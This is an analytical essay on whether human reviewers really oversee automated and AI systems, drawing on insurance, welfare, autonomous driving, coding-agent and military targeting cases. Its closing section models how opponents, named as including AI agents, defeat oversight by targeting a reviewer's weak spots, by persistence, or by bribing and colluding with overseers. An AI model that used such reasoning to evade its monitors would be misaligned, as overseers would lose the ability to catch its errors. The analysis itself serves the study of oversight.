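Performance targets can make an employer's wishes much more explicit. In the United States, a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after a hospital stay. Staff reportedly had targets for keeping patients' stays in nursing facilities close to the length the tool predicted. If so, an employee who thought a patient needed another two weeks would do worse against her target by saying so.

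The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care that the insurance policies covered. The litigation has not settled whether they did. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) records that a judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to proceed. Those two claims depend on the insurer's statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A court may therefore have to decide whether the people who formally made the decisions actually made them.

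UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage determinations, and has objected that two of the plaintiffs' requests for information rest on a "faulty premise" about how it uses the tool. In a statement repeated in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, says the tool is a guide that helps inform caregivers and families about the help a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

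According to the order, a US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests that the software played a part, but it doesn't isolate the software's effect from other changes that came when naviHealth took over the work. Denials may have risen because staff had to follow the tool, because they believed it, or because of a stricter policy that would have raised denials without it.

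The companies' personnel records could help distinguish these explanations. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care, going back to November 2017. It refused the plaintiffs' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. The insurer must also hand over its AI Review Board's documents about the tool.

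The case will not reach a verdict soon. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

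### Robodebt and the objection to a whole method

Australia's Robodebt scheme also had staff targets, but a caseworker handling a single file could not fix its most serious fault. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. Anyone who objected to this averaging needed a superior willing to stop it across the whole scheme.

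Several people objected to Robodebt. The royal commission's 2023 report found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that raising debts this way was inconsistent with the law. A compliance officer later took her concerns as far as the head of her department, but the scheme continued. In 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice concluded that the averaging was unlawful, and the department left the draft unfinished. The government abandoned the method only in late 2019, during a court challenge.

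The lawyers and the compliance officer reported the problem with Robodebt, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted. In the Polish job centres, by contrast, each counsellor could have corrected the case in front of her, though doing so would have had drawbacks for her. Better protection for dissenting staff might have produced more objections to Robodebt, but the early ones should have been enough to prompt action.

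### The moral crumple zone

When such a system fails publicly, the reviewer may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, as the EDPS explains, the roles are reversed, and the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

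The Uber test-car death in Tempe in 2018 is a common example. The safety driver had a working steering wheel and brake pedal and could have taken control at any time, but Uber had made most of the other choices that mattered. It had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A camera faced the driver, but managers seldom reviewed the footage, so a driver who looked away was unlikely to hear about it.

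In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. The driver wasn't watching the road, and her brakes worked, unlike the "reject" button of a caseworker who has no real power to overrule the system. The case does show how unevenly criminal responsibility can fall when both the operator and the company have contributed to a death. A second crew member or an active emergency brake might have prevented the collision despite her inattention.

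The EDPS worries that blaming one person also prevents learning. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures didn't help. The advice is sensible, but it shouldn't excuse every careless operator, since an investigation can find fault with both the operator and the design.

The driver in Tempe faced prosecution because she failed to intervene, while the counsellors in the Polish job centres feared trouble if they intervened. The difference may be how visible the harm is. A death on a public road leads to an investigation, but nobody investigates when a jobseeker misses a training course. Where the harm from a wrong output is hard to see, only an override leaves a record, so approving everything is safer for the employee.

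### What a low override rate can prove

Critics often cite low override rates as evidence of rubber-stamping, and the Polish rate of 0.58% looks damning. The EDPS raises a similar concern about VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also questions how independent the officers' judgement was.

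The caution is justified, because an override requires three things to happen. The reviewer has to form her own view, that view has to differ from the system's, and she has to act on the difference. The override rate is the product of the three shares, and very different workplaces can produce the same number. In these invented examples it is always 1%:

| Workplace | Cases judged independently | Disagreement in those cases | Disagreements acted on | Override rate |
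|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, excellent system | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Hurried reviewer, good system | 20% | 5% | 100% | 1% |
| Frightened reviewer, poor system | 100% | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Only the first workplace has reliable oversight. In the third, the reviewer sees 200 errors in every 1,000 cases and corrects 10. A manager who looks only at the override rate can't tell the three workplaces apart, and might conclude that the software is good in all of them.

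The Polish case is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the rate alone. Researchers also knew about the warnings, the managers who prohibited overrides, and the staff's dislike of the tool. Even so, an override rate of 0.58% doesn't mean that the software had real authority over the other 99.42% of decisions. Some counsellors shaped the result by choosing the answers, which made an official override unnecessary. The national average also hides local differences. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer made the final decision in many areas but was only one part of a broader assessment in others.

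A high override rate by itself would prove no more than a low one. Reviewers can overrule a system out of prejudice or distrust of computers. In its training materials, the Polish ministry told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a client's attitude and his answers, so some of the rare overrides may have penalised people who made a bad impression.

A low override rate means that people corrected few errors through the official channel. Counsellors changed about 6 profiles in every 1,000. If an independent check had found that 100 in every 1,000 were wrong, overrides could have fixed at most 6% of the errors, even if every override was right. But if only 5 in 1,000 had been wrong, the same rate would be compatible with excellent oversight. So the override rate is of little use without a separate measurement of the system's error rate.

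For a job centre, that could mean asking a second counsellor to assess a sample of clients without seeing the software's result. Where the two assessments differ, the office could ask the first counsellor whether she missed the problem or noticed it and kept quiet, after assuring her that an honest answer would not count against her. Where there is no such check, the EDPS suggests, as a cautious default, that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

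## How much time does a reviewer need, and what happens when there is less?

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 fraud flags a day and a proper review of each takes ten minutes. That is 10,000 minutes of work, so the office needs 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the budget covers only three, they have about 86 seconds per flag, however conscientious they are.

Even 21 reviewers have almost no slack. Working without a break, they can handle 1,008 flags a day, only eight more than arrive on an ordinary day. If 1,200 arrive in one day, 192 are left over, and the office needs 24 ordinary days to clear them. Many managers would tell the reviewers to hurry rather than wait that long.

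The three overworked reviewers could divide their time unevenly. They could give 144 flags the full ten minutes and leave the rest unread, or they could glance at 880 flags for 30 seconds each and spend just over eight minutes on each of the other 120. The second plan helps only if a glance shows which flags are doubtful, and the cleaner's flag would look ordinary until somebody opened his wage records.

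The ten-minute figure is an assumption. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect, but some of the extra time went to repairing the defect after they found it. An office could work out its own figure by planting known errors, varying the time reviewers get, and seeing when extra minutes stop helping.

A heavy caseload is a different problem from a short deadline. Let *N* be the number of cases in a day, *r* the time that one review takes, and *S* the reviewers' total working time. They can keep up only if

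*N* × *r* ≤ *S*.

Each case also has a window *w*, which runs from the moment the reviewer first sees the case until the harm occurs. If the intervention itself takes time *t*, the review must also satisfy

*r* ≤ *w* − *t*.

Hiring more people increases *S* but does not change *w*. A fraud flag can usually wait for weeks, so the benefits office only needs more staff. A crew that detects a missile 60 seconds before impact and needs 20 seconds to intercept it has 40 seconds to decide, regardless of the crew's size.

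### Insurance claims and coding agents

The best-known civilian example of very short reviews is also a staffing problem. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the same denials would have occupied more than 150 doctors full-time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

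Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software, PxDx, does not use AI and only checks whether the code for a treatment matches a diagnosis for which Cigna covers that treatment. It also said that these checks take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them.

This reply has some merit, since comparing two codes hardly requires a doctor. But if the comparison is enough to decide the claim, the doctor's signature adds nothing. Where a doctor's judgement is needed, 1.2 seconds is too short to exercise it, and the patient may still have to pay the bill.

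Programmers who use AI coding agents make frequent, smaller decisions, because many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of these requests, and said that approving so many leads to approval fatigue.

Most requests are probably harmless, so the 93%, like a low override rate, doesn't prove rubber-stamping. It does show that users rarely have a reason to refuse a request, which makes it harder to stay alert for the one that would delete a database.

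Experienced users seem to supervise differently. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. The figures don't show whether this prevented more harm, because people also interrupt an agent to add a detail or change their minds.

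A coding agent can wait hours for its user to answer a request. A user who approves one in two seconds is hurrying because there are many requests and they want to get on with the work.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In war, a reviewer can have little time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both airmen after its software classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command concluded that the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

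The software's role in these deaths is well established, although it followed fixed rules and would hardly count as AI today. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and acted within their rules for self-defence. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had no direct link to its headquarters. The crew's training had also done little to prepare them for false alarms. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had held fire.

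The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. One fatal mistake per 20,000 sorties would have been enough to produce two shootdowns. The board wanted operators to have more control.

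The crew had only a minute, but earlier choices had left them poorly equipped to use it. With a working link to headquarters, they might have learned that a British jet was on its way home.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Israeli army's use of a targeting tool called Lavender in Gaza is the most disputed of these cases. Lavender combines intelligence about people and marks those who may belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* cites interviews in which Israeli intelligence officers admitted to spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. They said they knew Lavender misidentified people in about 10% of cases. Many checked only that the target was a man, which would not catch a male civilian marked by mistake.

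Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* compares this account with the army's. The army says Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its output is not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say it is a preliminary step, and that lawyers and senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations and sometimes reject them. According to Elliott, the army has not explicitly denied the 20-second checks.

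Both sides agree that software helped find potential targets and that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about what those people did beforehand. Elliott suggests that the army may be describing how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war.

The officers also said that Lavender had marked 37,000 men. Checking each for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or 26 working days for one analyst. Checking each for ten minutes would take 26 analysts 30 working days. Gathering new evidence about each man would take far longer, but staffing alone can't explain why a check would last 20 seconds rather than ten minutes.

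Elliott's other calculation is less conclusive than it appears. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and doubts that they could have reviewed the targets diligently. But if they had shared the work equally, each would have had almost 17 minutes per target. Whether that was enough depends on how much work others had already done and how many strikes needed a lawyer's review.

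Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that not every target file requires legal review, and that having a lawyer for each file is a best practice that large-scale combat may not permit. He also criticised the reliance on unnamed sources. But his own experience supports careful review where possible. He had taken part in thousands of reviews and says that several times his concerns averted a strike that would have killed civilians.

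More time would not have solved every problem the officers described. They also said that commanders had loosened the criteria for killing people in their homes and raised the limit on how many civilians a strike could kill. A reviewer who spent an hour applying those rules could reach the same decision as one who spent 20 seconds.

### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Since 2017, the US military has used AI to find potential targets under a programme called Project Maven. Its Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, shows satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on one screen. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had searched drone footage by hand and "scaling operations meant scaling people". In the 2026 war with Iran, he said, the new tools had helped US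 forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

Proposing more targets no longer requires many more people, but reviewing more targets still does. When software multiplies the number of proposed targets, *N*, and the reviewing staff stays the same size, the time for each review shrinks in proportion. Just Security cites reports that the US selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but this isn't how long each review took, because many people worked in parallel and some targets had been on lists for years.

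*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier case, from the 2019 raid on Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

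If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to judge, in the middle of a raid, whether the people in it were a threat, and AI gave him one more such judgement to make.

Shabibi's analysis, a joint project of The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, also covers Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which relays the figures, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79.

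The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, and deaths per strike by a factor of about 1.3, from 0.39 to 0.52. Most of the increase in deaths therefore reflects the larger number of strikes. AI may have made some of the extra strikes possible, but the US government had also changed the rules in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but they can't show that it made them more dangerous.

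### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported at least 168 deaths, most of them children, though other counts are somewhat lower. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building was inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

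The school building seems to have been the missile's intended point of impact. A UN fact-finding mission reached that conclusion, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but the US government rejects the mission's report. A preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found that American forces were responsible and had relied on outdated data, which Human Rights Watch considers a failure to take all feasible precautions (*Iran*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

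Nobody outside the investigation knows what part AI played. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who say the base was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They think AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images. O'Connor, by contrast, mentions media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

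The accounts also differ on what the AI did in the wider campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for language models, scanning and summarising documents, though Maven as a whole could suggest targets. Neither account shows that software proposed the school.

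There is more evidence about the human failures. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Both accounts could be true, since a general warning about old data differs from a note about one building. But both rest on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has confirmed neither.

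If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders lacked time because of a schedule their own side had set. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the United States helped choose the day the war began. According to Albergotti, people would normally recheck a target like this in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Rechecking 1,000 targets for half an hour each over two days would take 32 people working eight hours a day, and the Maven system has more than 50,000 users.

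Half an hour would have helped only if the reviewers had checked the right evidence. Albergotti points out that they would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. The school also had a public website, so a simple internet search might have saved it. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says the military had reportedly added hundreds of new locations to its lists in the weeks before the attack, each with years of intelligence to read.

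A military that decides quickly on a strike can still review it slowly and carefully afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the answer afterwards matters most. Cohen's sources say that by early July the military had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review after Minab, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

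### Does speed rule out human control?

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review a target that there will be mistakes.

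Some people go further and argue that modern war is too fast for human control and that a side that insists on it will lose. Their concern about speed is reasonable. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that AI helps a military observe, decide and act faster than its adversary, which can change the outcome of a fight. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools let his leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

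The conclusion holds best where the enemy's next move determines how much time the reviewer has. An incoming missile, for example, will arrive whether or not the reviewer has reached a decision. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill that three members of the US House introduced in July 2026, reflects this constraint. It would require human oversight of lethal AI weapons but exempt missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

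Adding a person to such a decision doesn't necessarily make it safer. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decision to fire, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew. Some of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

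Buildings, on the other hand, don't move. If an army has known about a fixed target for years, an extra hour of checking will rarely help the enemy. Mobile targets fall in between. A missile launcher may move within minutes, and troops under fire can't wait for a legal review. A surprise attack makes even fixed targets somewhat urgent, because soldiers and equipment may leave them once the bombing starts. That is a reason to finish the checks before the first strike, while the attacker still controls the timing.

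A process can include a review and still be much faster than it used to be, but people who argue from speed also tend to treat any delay as a return to the old pace. Suppose planning a strike used to take three days and now takes ten seconds. Adding a half-hour review would still leave the process more than 140 times as fast as before. Most of the military advantage would remain, except against targets that can escape or attack within that half hour.

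It is also unclear how much the fastest pace achieved in Iran. O'Connor reports that by July, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued into November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. A slower campaign might have gone worse, but there is no way to test that.

### Setting limits, slowing down and waiting

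When there is too little time for any review, people can set a system's limits in advance. A commander can decide before an attack which area a defensive system may cover, what kinds of object it may fire at and how long it may operate automatically. Coding agents can be limited in a similar way, which leaves few enough permission requests for a person to read. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut its permission requests by 84% in the company's own use.

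Limits work well only if the people who set them correctly predict what the system will face. The Patriot's limits included overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, which let it classify a friendly plane, a Tornado, as a missile. Tighter criteria would have protected the Tornado but might have let a real missile through. When an opponent moves fast, people may not have time to correct a bad limit during an attack, and an opponent who learns the limits can try to stay outside them.

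Slowing the process down works when there is enough time to review each target properly but reviewers have too many to handle. The House bill would do this by requiring commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This would take staff time and, against a mobile enemy, mean missing some targets. A military could reduce both problems by reserving the faster process for targets that are likely to move, though commanders in a hurry would have a reason to classify every target that way.

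*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes that, when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system be suspended in comparable missions until an independent review has examined the data and the approval process. After Minab, such a rule might have interrupted the use of a faulty target list. It would also have taken a tool away from US forces while Iran was firing back, and an enemy would gain by falsely claiming civilian deaths.

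The third option is to make inaction the default, as in a benefits office that keeps paying flagged claimants until somebody has investigated. A backlog then reduces the number of actions without making them worse. With a coding agent, the drawback is that the user sits idle for an hour.

In missile defence it can cost lives. As a crude illustration, suppose a real missile would kill 100 people, and shooting down a friendly plane would kill two. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths if

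*p* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 2,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 2%. A crew that waited until it was sure would be making a terrible mistake. But if the same object could only damage an empty runway, the calculation would favour holding fire, so a single default for every situation will sometimes be wrong.

For a building on a target list, waiting usually does less harm than approving a strike too soon. If the reviewer waits, the army may still be able to strike a military target the next day, but if she approves too soon and the building is a school, nobody can undo the strike. Waiting becomes more dangerous when the building holds something about to be used, such as missiles ready for launch, but someone needs evidence of that, and looking for it is part of the review.

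## What changes when someone wants the oversight to fail?

A tired or hurried reviewer misses some errors, but nobody chooses which ones. An opponent can learn which errors she tends to miss and send her those.

The opponent may be an outsider such as a fraud ring or an enemy army, an insider who gains if the system keeps running, or the AI system itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that oversight is itself a target for criminals, foreign governments and AI agents. It connects the threats to Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. Bribery, for example, corrupts an overseer's intentions, while coercion takes away her self-control. The paper identifies possible threats but does not measure how often attacks succeed.

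Outside AI, people have bribed, killed and deceived overseers. Leonard Francis, whose company serviced US Navy ships in Asian ports, bribed naval officers for years while overcharging the navy. He also bribed a naval investigator, who passed him files from the inquiries into his company. In Brazil in 2004, gunmen murdered three labour inspectors and their driver near the town of Unaí, and a court later convicted a wealthy farmer of ordering the killings. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived US aviation officials about the 737 MAX software that pilots later struggled to override. (A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.)

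More authority would not have made Francis's investigator a better overseer. It would have made him worth a larger bribe.

### Average reliability and the worst case

Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of common faults, which make up 90% of all faults, and 20% of rare ones, which make up the other 10%. If faults arise by accident, the share that she misses is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125.

A reviewer's manager can truthfully report that she catches 87.5% of faults, even if she catches only 20% of a rare kind. An opponent who knows this will use only that kind and succeed 80% of the time.

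The average can also mislead a manager about which training to choose. Training that raised her success with common faults from 95% to 99% would lift the average to 91.1%, and training that raised her success with rare faults from 20% to 60% would lift it to nearly the same figure, 91.5%. But the first would leave the opponent's success rate at 80%, while the second would cut it to 40%.

Oversight can catch far less when someone is trying to defeat it than it does on average. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of the hidden defects overall, but they fixed one defect only 8% of the time, and someone who wanted bad code to get through would have chosen that one.

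An opponent who doesn't know the weak spot can still succeed by persistence. If a fraud ring submits 20 false claims of the common kind, and the reviewer's chance of catching each is an independent 95%, at least one gets through with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The office's response after she catches a false claim therefore matters a great deal. If the office only rejects the claim, the ring learns something about what she checks and can try again tomorrow.

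### The inspection game

Opponents also respond to how often anyone checks. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compares a person deciding whether to go out when it may rain with a driver deciding whether to speed when the police may be near. The chance of rain doesn't depend on who goes out, but the police patrol more when more people speed. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather.

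The standard tool for such situations is the *inspection game*, which researchers have applied to arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). In the benefits office, a fraud ring decides whether to file a false claim, and the caseworker decides whether to check it. She loses *c* if she checks, which covers her time and any trouble it causes her, and *L* if she lets a false claim through. The ring gains *G* from a false claim that nobody checks and loses *P* if she catches it. We assume for now that a check always exposes fraud.

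| | Caseworker checks | Caseworker does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Ring files a false claim | Ring loses *P*, caseworker loses *c* | Ring gains *G*, caseworker loses *L* |
| Ring files an honest claim | Caseworker loses *c* | Nobody gains or loses |

Neither the caseworker nor the ring can settle into a fixed habit. If she checks everything, the ring stops cheating. Her checks then find nothing, so she stops checking, and the ring starts cheating again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably, with the caseworker checking and the ring cheating at rates that neither would gain by changing.

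Let *v* be the share of claims that are false. Checking a claim costs the caseworker *c*, and leaving it unchecked costs her *v* × *L* on average. If the second figure were larger, she would check everything and the ring would retreat. If it were smaller, she would check nothing and the ring would cheat more. The two sides settle where the costs are equal:

*v* × *L* = *c*, so *v* = *c* / *L*.

With *L* at 20 and *c* at 2, 10% of claims are false. If her manager then starts to punish caseworkers who hold up payments, *c* rises to 10 and the share of false claims rises to 50%, although nothing about the ring has changed.

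The same reasoning gives the share of claims that she checks, *q*. The ring expects to gain (1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *P* from cheating, and this equals zero when

*q* = *G* / (*G* + *P*).

The penalty *P* appears in this formula but not in the formula for violations. If *G* and *P* are both 10, she checks half the claims. If the government raises the penalty to 90, she checks a tenth of them, because fewer checks are needed to deter the ring. Since 10% of claims are still false, the share that are both false and unchecked rises from 5% to 9%.

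Tsebelis concludes that reducing violations requires changing what the monitor gains and loses. For the benefits office, that would mean making checks less work for the caseworker, or making it matter more to her when she misses something.

### Where the model fails

This surprising result depends on some strong assumptions, including that both sides reason their way to the stable outcome. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested it on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some could steal money from each other, and others could pay to inspect them and earn a reward for each theft they uncovered. A theft earned the thief 5 points, and the punishment was a loss of either 6 or 25. The theory predicted that the harsher punishment would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%.

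Inspections did fall, though by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. So penalties deter real people, at least over 15 rounds. In a later experiment with 200 people, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) found that better rewards for inspectors reduced crime, as the theory predicts. They also led to more inspections, which the theory doesn't predict. The results of both experiments fit the advice to improve the overseer's incentives better than the claim that penalties are useless.

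The model also assumes that the overseer can't commit herself in advance. In Tsebelis's account, the police relax as soon as drivers behave, which is why drivers start speeding again. But suppose a computer picks claims at random and the caseworker has to check each one it picks. With *G* and *P* at 10, checking slightly more than half the claims makes the ring lose by cheating, on average. If the penalty is 90, checking slightly more than a tenth is enough. Under a binding schedule, harsh penalties therefore do help, because the office needs fewer checks.

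In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) considers an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. He proves that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. But the other side can count the inspections, and once they run out it is free to cheat. An office that uses up its monthly quota of checks by the 20th has this problem.

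Organisations struggle to keep to such a schedule because, if it works, the checks find almost nothing, and somebody will propose cutting them to save money.

Checks that often fail make the outcome much worse. If a check exposes only a share *d* of false claims, the stable rate of violations becomes *c* / (*d* × *L*). For the rare faults that our reviewer catches 20% of the time, with *c* at 2 and *L* at 20, that is

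2 / (0.2 × 20) = 50%,

compared with 10% when checks never fail. This holds only if the penalty is severe, say 90. With a penalty of 10, the ring would expect to gain 6 points from each false claim even if she checked all of them, and so it would always cheat.

Some opponents don't fear the penalty, so oversight can't rely on deterring them. A criminal in a country that won't extradite him loses little when a caseworker rejects a claim, and an enemy army is already at war. Oversight has to catch each of their attempts, which makes the reviewer's weakest spot a problem again.

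The most questionable quantity in the model is *L*, the overseer's own loss, which may have little to do with the damage. Forschung Sachsen-Anhalt's *Optimal contracts for agents who play inspection games*, a German project description, points out that the harm from a bad act does not appear in the monitor's payoffs. If a claimant loses three months' rent to a missed error and the caseworker loses nothing, her *L* is zero and she has no selfish reason to check anything. The same is true whenever *c* is larger than *L*. Many caseworkers would check anyway because they care about claimants, which in the model means their *L* is higher than their employer made it.

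### Paying the overseer to look away

An overseer who has every reason to check can still accept payment to keep quiet about what she finds. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that he developed into a well-known 1986 article. He describes a factory in which a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner can't judge their quality, so she hires an engineer to inspect a sample and report the number of faults.

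Without secret payments, a flat salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, since he gains nothing by lying. The owner can then cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports many faults. Once the worker can secretly pay the engineer, both do better if the engineer reports few faults and they share the extra wages. In this example, the engineer's reports become worthless, and the owner might as well not employ him.

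The result is less extreme if the owner learns something about quality from another source. If customers return faulty pieces, for example, she can tie the engineer's pay to the returns. An office that uses AI could similarly track successful appeals against decisions a reviewer approved.

The owner's other option is to outbid the worker. Let *S* be what the other side would lose if the overseer reported the truth, which is also the most it would pay her to keep quiet. A secret payment is usually worth less to her than it costs the payer, because she can't spend it openly or because it comes as favours. Let *k* be the fraction that she values. Ignoring her conscience and the risk of punishment, she reports only if her reward *R* satisfies

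*R* > *k* × *S*.

Suppose a supplier would lose a contract worth €1 million in profit if a reviewer revealed its software's true error rate, and *k* is one half. The reviewer's reward would have to exceed €500,000. Few public offices could pay that, and a large reward for reporting faults would tempt reviewers to invent some, much as the bonus in the benefits office led to false fraud findings.

It is usually cheaper to make her silence harder to buy. A real prospect of prison adds to what a briber has to offer, and so does a rule that two people must agree. Tirole argues that long relationships help people to collude, which may explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants around. (Rotation has a price, since a reviewer who moves every year never gets to know the system well.)

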